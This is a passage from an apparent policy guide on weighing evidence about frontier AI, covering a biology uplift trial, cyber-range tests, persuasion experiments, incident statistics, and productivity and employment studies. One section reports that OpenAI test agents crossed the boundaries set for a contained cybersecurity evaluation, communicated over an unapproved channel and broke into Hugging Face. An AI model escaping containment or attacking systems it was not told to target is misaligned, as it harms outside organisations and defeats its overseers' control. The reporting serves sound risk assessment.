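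The trial does not show that 2026 models are safe. Its participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only towards the end. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, and trained biologists would be better at spotting wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

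She also can't conclude from the trial that the models are dangerous. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for hazardous requests, were off. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Some of these choices make the trial overstate what a malicious beginner could do with a public product, while the short training probably makes it understate what a determined beginner could learn. No one knows how much these errors offset each other.

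The trial gives her a baseline for mid-2025 and a reusable method. Publication took about six months, so a government that wants current figures would have to keep a laboratory and a protocol ready and repeat the trial with new models. The results also help in assessing benefits, such as whether a college could use AI to train laboratory technicians faster. They suggest that beginners may get started sooner, but there is no good evidence yet that more of them will finish.

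### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company, and the other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget per attempt was multiplied by a given factor, and the researchers saw no plateau.

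AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the company range, called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solutions, from April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results, as does Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* for a much harder range called Zero Energy.

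| Range | Published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
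| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. For six in ten, it runs from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that Mythos Preview's apparent improvement between April and May could be luck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's samples were too small to distinguish the two models with any confidence.

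The Zero Energy result is statistically much firmer. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 independent attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions, so the difference between the generations is real. AISI spent five months building this range and did not plant any route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

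The remaining uncertainty is how far the result applies to real networks, and more runs on the same range would not reduce it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and the target was a small network without the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

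Other features of the test make the result an underestimate. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the models, and it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do under test conditions, but the figure is not a floor for success against a real company, which may have a security team.

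Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. He said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. A policymaker can therefore worry about weakly defended organisations without believing that the best-defended ones are now helpless.

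Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, tested both breaking in and evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular and AISI use "hardened" for different targets, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that skill at breaking in has grown faster than skill at going unnoticed. If so, spending on monitoring should still reduce the harm, at least for now.

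AISI says defenders have also reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. But its ranges measure only attacks, and a policymaker has no equivalent figure for how much faster the same models could help a hospital or a water company repair its systems.

### Persuasion against skilled humans

Persuasive AI could help fraudsters and foreign propaganda campaigns, but also charities and vaccination services. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with skilled human persuaders. Researchers at Oxford, AISI and elsewhere ran four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

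In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win £1,000.

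AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the fundraisers by 5.9 and the ordinary workers by 8.2. The debaters then spent eight hours practising with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

This suggests that the advantage came mainly from the number of factual claims the AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A government that wants to limit the harm therefore could not rely much on the audience's judgement and would have to focus on the people who build and deploy the systems.

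In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct difference between the two is a better measure, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

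Most of this effect faded within five to ten months of the conversations. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their views again. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

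How much this matters depends on when people make the decision. A slow change in public opinion would require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether their effects add up. A scam needs to work only once, on the same afternoon, and a campaign in the last days before a vote might not need a lasting effect either. But the experiments measured views on policies and gifts of up to £1, which differ greatly from casting a vote or handing over a life's savings. The participants had also agreed to take part and received payment. A campaign would have to find people willing to talk to a stranger for fifteen minutes, and for mass persuasion that difficulty may matter more than the quality of the argument.

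### Companies' own agents as the intruders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to. They were working on a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment OpenAI believed was contained, and they crossed the boundaries OpenAI had set in pursuit of a better result. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published its own findings alongside those of outside researchers.

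The main independent source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his own post of the same title that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, had communicated over a channel that OpenAI had not approved. METR states that, apart from cases marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

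Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI admitted missing warning signs in the preceding weeks. Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models also entered real systems without authorisation during tests. All three companies traced the incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, its outside testing firm, Irregular, made the mistake.

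Requiring developers to check network connections before a test might have prevented the accidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic. It would have done less at OpenAI, where agents worked around restrictions that were already in place. In both kinds of case, the model was able to attack a real system and did so without being told to attack that target.

The number of known cases kept rising through the autumn as the companies searched their records. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of 141,000 transcripts and later disclosed a fourth. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the scan relied on an AI search that missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found only while assembling material for METR. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by late September. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI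 Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* describes a review of around 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI expects to take months.

A higher count of incidents can mean only that companies searched for longer. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, and that some of the other activity resembled spam, such as agents leaving messages on public websites. The Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of security incidents under investigation at AI companies in the tens of thousands. The autumn's figures thus include one very serious attack, more than 100 notified organisations and tens of thousands of events to examine. Because these figures count different things, anyone who quotes one needs to specify what it counts.

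### Attacks by people using AI

When outsiders carry out an attack, it is often hard to establish whether AI was involved at all. In late November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. But the government has not identified the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his assessment is not a completed forensic finding. The DWP's own notice describes an active investigation, with no evidence so far that customers' data was lost.

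IBTimes UK also reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

Unlike the biology trial, a list of AI incidents has no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the damage AI caused. If a criminal uses AI in an attack he would have carried out anyway, the attack belongs on the list, but AI may have added little to the damage. If AI lets him attack 50 organisations instead of five, it has caused most of the damage, even though each attack looks ordinary. To tell these cases apart, the NCSC would need the total number of attacks over time, including those without AI, and an estimate of how many there would have been if criminals had not had AI.

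### What incident databases can count

Several organisations record AI incidents in public databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs one that draws its cases from news reports. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The volunteer-supported AI Incident Database also relies largely on published reports, which members of the public can submit.

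A regulator can use such collections to find kinds of harm she had not thought of, see which industries and countries report them, and look up how earlier cases unfolded. She can also use them to correct a claim that something has never happened.

A policymaker cannot calculate a rate of harm from incident databases alone, because they don't record how many times the harm could have occurred. That would require figures such as hours of agent use or the number of companies that deployed a system, most of which only developers and their customers have. The databases also miss unreported incidents. Newspapers cover fatal accidents, but a company that loses money to a faulty agent may prefer not to disclose it. Collectors are also more likely to find a story in English than one in a language they search less thoroughly.

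The count of reported incidents can be badly misleading. Suppose that it doubles in a year while use of AI triples, and that journalists, now more interested in the subject, report 15% of incidents instead of 10%. The true number of incidents has then risen by a third, and the number per use has fallen by more than half. With different assumptions about use and reporting, the same doubling could hide a much steeper rise, and she cannot tell from the database alone which has happened.

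Anthropic's scan found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. That rate is too low because the total includes runs in which the agent had no internet connection and so could not have broken into an outside company's systems. Counting only the runs with a connection would give a smaller denominator and a higher rate. The search also missed a case, so the numerator was too low as well.

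OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard yet for reporting this kind of behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what independent investigators would need includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and tools to search the training data for how often similar incidents occurred. This access would let investigators calculate incident rates. Even just requiring companies to report the number of test runs with internet access alongside the number of incidents would make their disclosures far more useful.

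### How much a clean record is worth

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and people who oppose new rules sometimes offer this as evidence that the danger is small. Suppose that a catastrophe has a constant average rate of λ per year and that one occurrence does not affect the next. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

P(no event in T years) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate λ compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which the chance of no catastrophe in T years is 5%. That rate is ln(20)/T, or roughly 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. After three years of wide use without a catastrophe, the upper bound is therefore about one catastrophe a year.

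The record by itself can rule out only catastrophe rates higher than one a year. That does not make one a year likely, and most people who worry about catastrophes have much lower rates in mind.

| True average rate | Chance of three clean years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One in 10 years | 74% |
| One in 100 years | 97% |
| One in 1,000 years | 99.7% |

A clean record was likely in every row but the top one, so it does little to distinguish among the others. A policymaker who thinks rates of one in 10 years and one in 100 years are equally plausible would, after three clean years, raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 57%. For most purposes she has learned almost nothing, although the two rates would justify very different policies. She would need 300 clean years to bring the upper bound down to 1% a year from the record alone.

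Counting uses instead of years does not solve this problem. A billion sessions without a catastrophe show that the chance per session is at most about three in a billion. But if people run another billion sessions, the upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes is again about three, and if use grows tenfold, it is about 30.

Assuming a constant rate also favors the optimistic view. The models of 2023 could not have carried out the attacks that AISI observed in December 2026, so their clean record is weak evidence about the safety of today's systems. Safeguards have also changed, which could have lowered the rate. An argument for low risk therefore needs more than the absence of disasters, such as evidence that a particular link in the chain is missing.

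### How much one incident is worth

A single incident is also weak evidence about frequency. The Hugging Face attack showed that a company's agents could break into another company without being instructed to, and it showed this more conclusively than a laboratory test could have, because every step had to work in the real world. But if a policymaker knows only that one such event has occurred in three years, the 95% interval for the average rate runs from about one every 120 years to nearly two a year.

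The circumstances of an incident also limit what it can show about other cases. OpenAI's agents were working on a test of hacking skill, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an agent that books travel would attack anyone. The roughly 700 agents in the attack were also in contact with one another, so their actions were not independent events, and a database could reasonably record the attack as one incident. An insurer who counted it as 700 would greatly overestimate how often such attacks happen, but would still need the number of agents to judge how large a single event can become.

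Rates are easier to measure for smaller, more frequent events. Suppose a company runs 10,000 comparable and independent agent tests with internet access and finds an unauthorised action in 20 of them. The rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%, which is precise enough to compare with next year's models. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from this rate requires further assumptions about how often a small breach becomes a large one, and risk modellers have to state and defend those assumptions separately.

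## Economic and field studies of gains and job losses

A company that says its AI assistant saves every employee an hour a day has usually not measured what those employees would have done without it or how they used the hour. Economists can measure gains on a single task, across a firm or across a whole economy, and the measured gain usually shrinks as the scope widens.

### From tasks to finished products

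Some of the best task-level evidence comes from call centres. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by about 30% among the less experienced, according to Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ может добавлять работы* reports that in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, 4,867 developers with access to an assistant completed 26% more tasks on average. But a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

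*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for more than two years. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

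That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using other developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control. In their main estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

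The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI. It set no limit on spending on the tools, and He and colleagues suggest reading their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Even at this company, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Many banks and government departments run on software that dates from well before 2022.

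The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, because the company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though that measure would miss code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

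*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied the gains from AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

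| What they counted | Output relative to matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain shrinks because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for release, and AI speeds up those steps much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

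Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. If the amount of code becomes infinite, finished output rises by only 26%.

Released software benefits no one until people use it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use within three months of launch. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find good ones, and the data do not show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

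Company-wide surveys find a similar gap. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. By Kommersant's account, 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. American executives surveyed by two regional Federal Reserve banks were more positive, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

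One reason may be that when one worker saves time with AI, someone else often loses time. Kommersant cites a survey of 1,150 American workers in which 40% said that in the previous month they had received AI-made material too thin to use. They estimated that they lost almost two hours each time. Nobody compared those hours with the time the senders saved, so the survey doesn't show a net loss, but a study based only on the senders' answers will overestimate the gain.

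### Health, science and public services

In health, some of the strongest evidence comes from a narrower kind of AI than frontier models. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without the support of an image-recognition program. Radiologists with the program detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The program only analyzes mammograms, so a law on frontier models might not affect it. A policymaker who hears that such a law would lead to deaths should first ask whether the medical system in question is a frontier model.

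The evidence from public services is weaker. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its own Copilot trial found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. A public-sector study of coding tools, cited by He et al., also found no significant change. Developers have since improved the tools used in these trials, so the results are more useful for deciding how to measure savings than for estimating how much time a 2026 model can save.

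Some reported results from AI in science are impressive, and others are unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize, among the signs that AI is speeding up research. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so mathematics is one of the few fields where outsiders can verify a company's claim directly.

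Economics is harder to check. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich has built a system that writes studies of government policies, and he and a colleague used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of its papers. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that the verifier found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. A separate check of 100 papers from leading journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, but the gap is large. A ministry that used such a system to evaluate its policies would have to pay people to find the errors.

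An AI company's list of discoveries, like a database of incidents, has no comparison group. It leaves out failed attempts and what researchers would have found without AI, so a policymaker cannot base a budget figure on it.

### How economists estimate the effect on a whole economy

Most estimates for a whole economy start from a product of three factors:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × adoption × saving per task

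Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 35% of the economy, firms doing 20% of this work have adopted it, and it saves 30% of the cost of each task. With these invented but plausible numbers, the economy is 2.1% more productive than it would be without AI. The table shows what could happen by the end of 2029.

| Change over three years | Calculation | Total gain | Added in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
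| None | 35% × 20% × 30% | 2.1% | 0 |
| Adoption rises to 30% | 35% × 30% × 30% | 3.15% | 1.05 points |
| Saving rises to 45% | 35% × 20% × 45% | 3.15% | 1.05 points |
| Both | 35% × 30% × 45% | 4.7% | 2.6 points |
| Both, and AI affects half of all tasks | 50% × 30% × 45% | 6.75% | 4.65 points |

Modest changes in the inputs are therefore enough to raise the estimated gain from about a third of a percentage point a year to more than 1.5 points.

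The first row's estimate that AI has already raised productivity by 2.1% looks too high. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on American productivity so far and concluded that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. One likely reason for the gap is that firms that have adopted AI use it for only some of the tasks it could help with, while the formula assumes they use it for all of them. If they use it for only a quarter of those tasks, every gain in the table would be a quarter as large.

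MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs behind several published estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024, as did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one for three scenarios up to 2030. All of them also multiply by labour's share of income, between 53.5% and 60%, because they count only savings on labour.

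| Estimate | Tasks affected | Adoption | Saving per task | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 2.10 points |

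(Korinek and colleagues express savings in logarithms. Their 0.80 means that the cost of a task falls by 55%.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than about three times his. Over three years, his estimate amounts to a gain of 0.2% and theirs to 2%. The inputs depend partly on judgement, so more data on one of them will not settle the disagreement.

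In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to several countries. They assumed a 30% productivity gain per task, based on the most precise experiments available, and estimated the share of tasks exposed to AI in each industry, from 10–30% in farming, mining and construction to 50–80% in finance, software and professional services. They based adoption rates on the spread of earlier technologies, with electricity as the slow case and mobile phones as the fast one.

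OECD researchers estimate that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, and between 0.2 and 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which rely more on manufacturing. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom of the 1990s. If the gains were spread evenly, the OECD range would add up to between 0.6% and 4% over three years. But the estimates assume that adoption follows an S-curve and starts slowly, so the first three years would probably bring less than that.

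Korinek and colleagues find a much wider range once they add the extra capital that firms would install. In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and note that today's muted data are consistent with either a small effect or the start of a very large one. They work for an institute that belongs to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how governments see AI. They publish their inputs, so a sceptical finance ministry can substitute its own.

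These formulas mostly count savings on existing work, so they miss new products and benefits that people don't pay for. They also omit some of the review work that He and colleagues measured. Faster research could eventually matter more than either omission, but in the Korinek model it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical work still slows research. The researchers call this estimate a likely lower bound.

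National statistics will not quickly establish AI's economic effects. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the American accounts have no line for AI, and their finding of a productivity gain depends on how they set up the model. Growth figures also mix the effects of using AI with those of building data centres. Canada bought 28% more computer equipment in the first half of 2026, but Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP* reports an estimate that three quarters of it was imported and that the net effect on GDP was neutral.

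### Employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most discussed evidence of job losses. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations.

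The 19% gap is a relative difference. From November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which leaves the more exposed group 19% behind (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

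The same records show no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall in their employment amounts to less than 0.6% of all jobs. That could easily go unnoticed in a national average, though it matters a great deal to someone leaving university.

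Whether AI caused the gap is much less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap narrows when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) agree that young workers in these fields are struggling but do not think AI is the cause. Social Europe cites a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career employment. In Australia, outcomes for entry-level workers have mostly held up. Other researchers blame remote work, which makes new recruits harder to train.

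The Danish result weakens the case for blaming AI, but it does not rule AI out. Firms may stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, or because a competitor that uses it has taken their business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap persisted when they excluded technology firms and when they controlled for remote work and interest rates. The gap's recent widening is stronger evidence of AI's effect than its first appearance. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies of American and British hiring found similar declines beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so few firms could have changed their hiring because of it by then.

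In surveys of executives, Baslandze and colleagues also find that firms expect few job losses overall in the near term, with larger cuts at large firms and a shift from routine clerical work to skilled technical roles. A policymaker can therefore reject the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but she cannot rule it out by 2029. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment in 2030 ranges from almost unchanged to nearly 12% across the Korinek scenarios.

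### The cost of delay

Restricting a new model postpones some benefits and prevents others entirely. A firm that receives better accounting software in April instead of January loses three months of savings but keeps the software afterwards. If a medical tool is delayed by the same three months, a patient who dies in March never receives the treatment that could have saved them. A permanent ban, or a test so expensive that the developer abandons the product, also prevents the benefits that a delay would only postpone.

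The earlier example, in which better models alone added 1.05% to output over three years, gives a rough idea of the economic cost of a testing rule. Suppose this gain builds up evenly and the rule delays every new model by three months. At the end of 2029, output would be about 0.09% lower than without the rule. The lost output over the three years would total about 0.25% of one year's GDP, or $75 billion in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's. If firms used AI for only a quarter of the tasks it could help with, the loss would be about $19 billion.

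An opponent of the rule might count the whole benefit of better models over the three years as its cost, which would overstate the cost about sixfold. Firms can also keep adopting existing models while evaluators test the next one. But the estimate is too low if developers can't start work on one model until the previous one passes. After three models, the delays would then add up to nine months instead of three. A legislator should therefore ask whether a test can run alongside development.

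A delay often harms different people from those it protects. Patients and customers lose the better service, and less experienced workers, who gained most in the call centre study, lose the AI's help. Developers lose revenue, but part of that is money their customers keep, so adding it to the customers' losses would count some of the loss twice. Young people in exposed occupations may gain, since they have more time to find other work. The policymaker cannot determine from these effects alone how large a loss to accept for a lower chance of catastrophe, because that also depends on the rule she uses to decide.

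### How far adoption limits the gains by 2029

Adoption figures vary widely with the question asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) reports from Census Bureau data that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, compared with 69% in the four-country survey. The surveys sample different firms and use different questions, so the two figures don't show a trend. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

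Filippucci and colleagues expect between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034. If adoption rose in a straight line from 18% at the end of 2025 to those levels, it would reach between 23% and 37% by the end of 2029. These figures are rough because the 18% comes from another source, which defines adoption differently, but they suggest that most firms will still not be using AI in their core business when the planning period ends.

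In the worked example, adoption limits the gains more than capability does. Today's models would raise productivity by 10.5% if every firm used them for every task they can help with. If adoption stays at 20%, a model that cut the cost of those tasks to zero would raise productivity by only 7%. Better models could raise that 7% limit by helping with more kinds of tasks, but firms would still have to adopt them.

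Adoption is slow because firms have to change how they work, which is harder than buying the tool. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that firms gain little when they insert a new technology into their existing work, and that the large gains come when they redesign the work and retrain people. The company studied by He and colleagues took ten months to double its output of pull requests, even with willing managers and unlimited access to the tools. A hospital with old software and strict rules on patient data would probably take longer.

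Capability also affects adoption. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and an agent that can both write and review code removes one of the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues measured. Software companies might therefore achieve large gains well before 2029. In most other industries, the pace of adoption will probably limit gains until then, and a government that wants benefits within three years may get more from training staff and replacing old computer systems than from having the next model a few months sooner. Criminals face fewer of these obstacles. A small group of attackers can start using a new model on the day of its release, so some harms could arrive years before the economic gains.

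## Expert judgement: surveys, Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure how often it does so, or run a field study on a model that doesn't exist. For such questions a policymaker has to rely on people's judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. Its results depend heavily on how the organisers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

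### How a sound elicitation works

The organisers first need a resolvable question, meaning one whose answer people would agree on once the forecast date has passed. "What losses from cyber-enabled crime will the FBI report for 2028?" is resolvable because the FBI publishes a total every year, whereas "Will AI make cybercrime much worse by 2029?" leaves "much worse" undefined.

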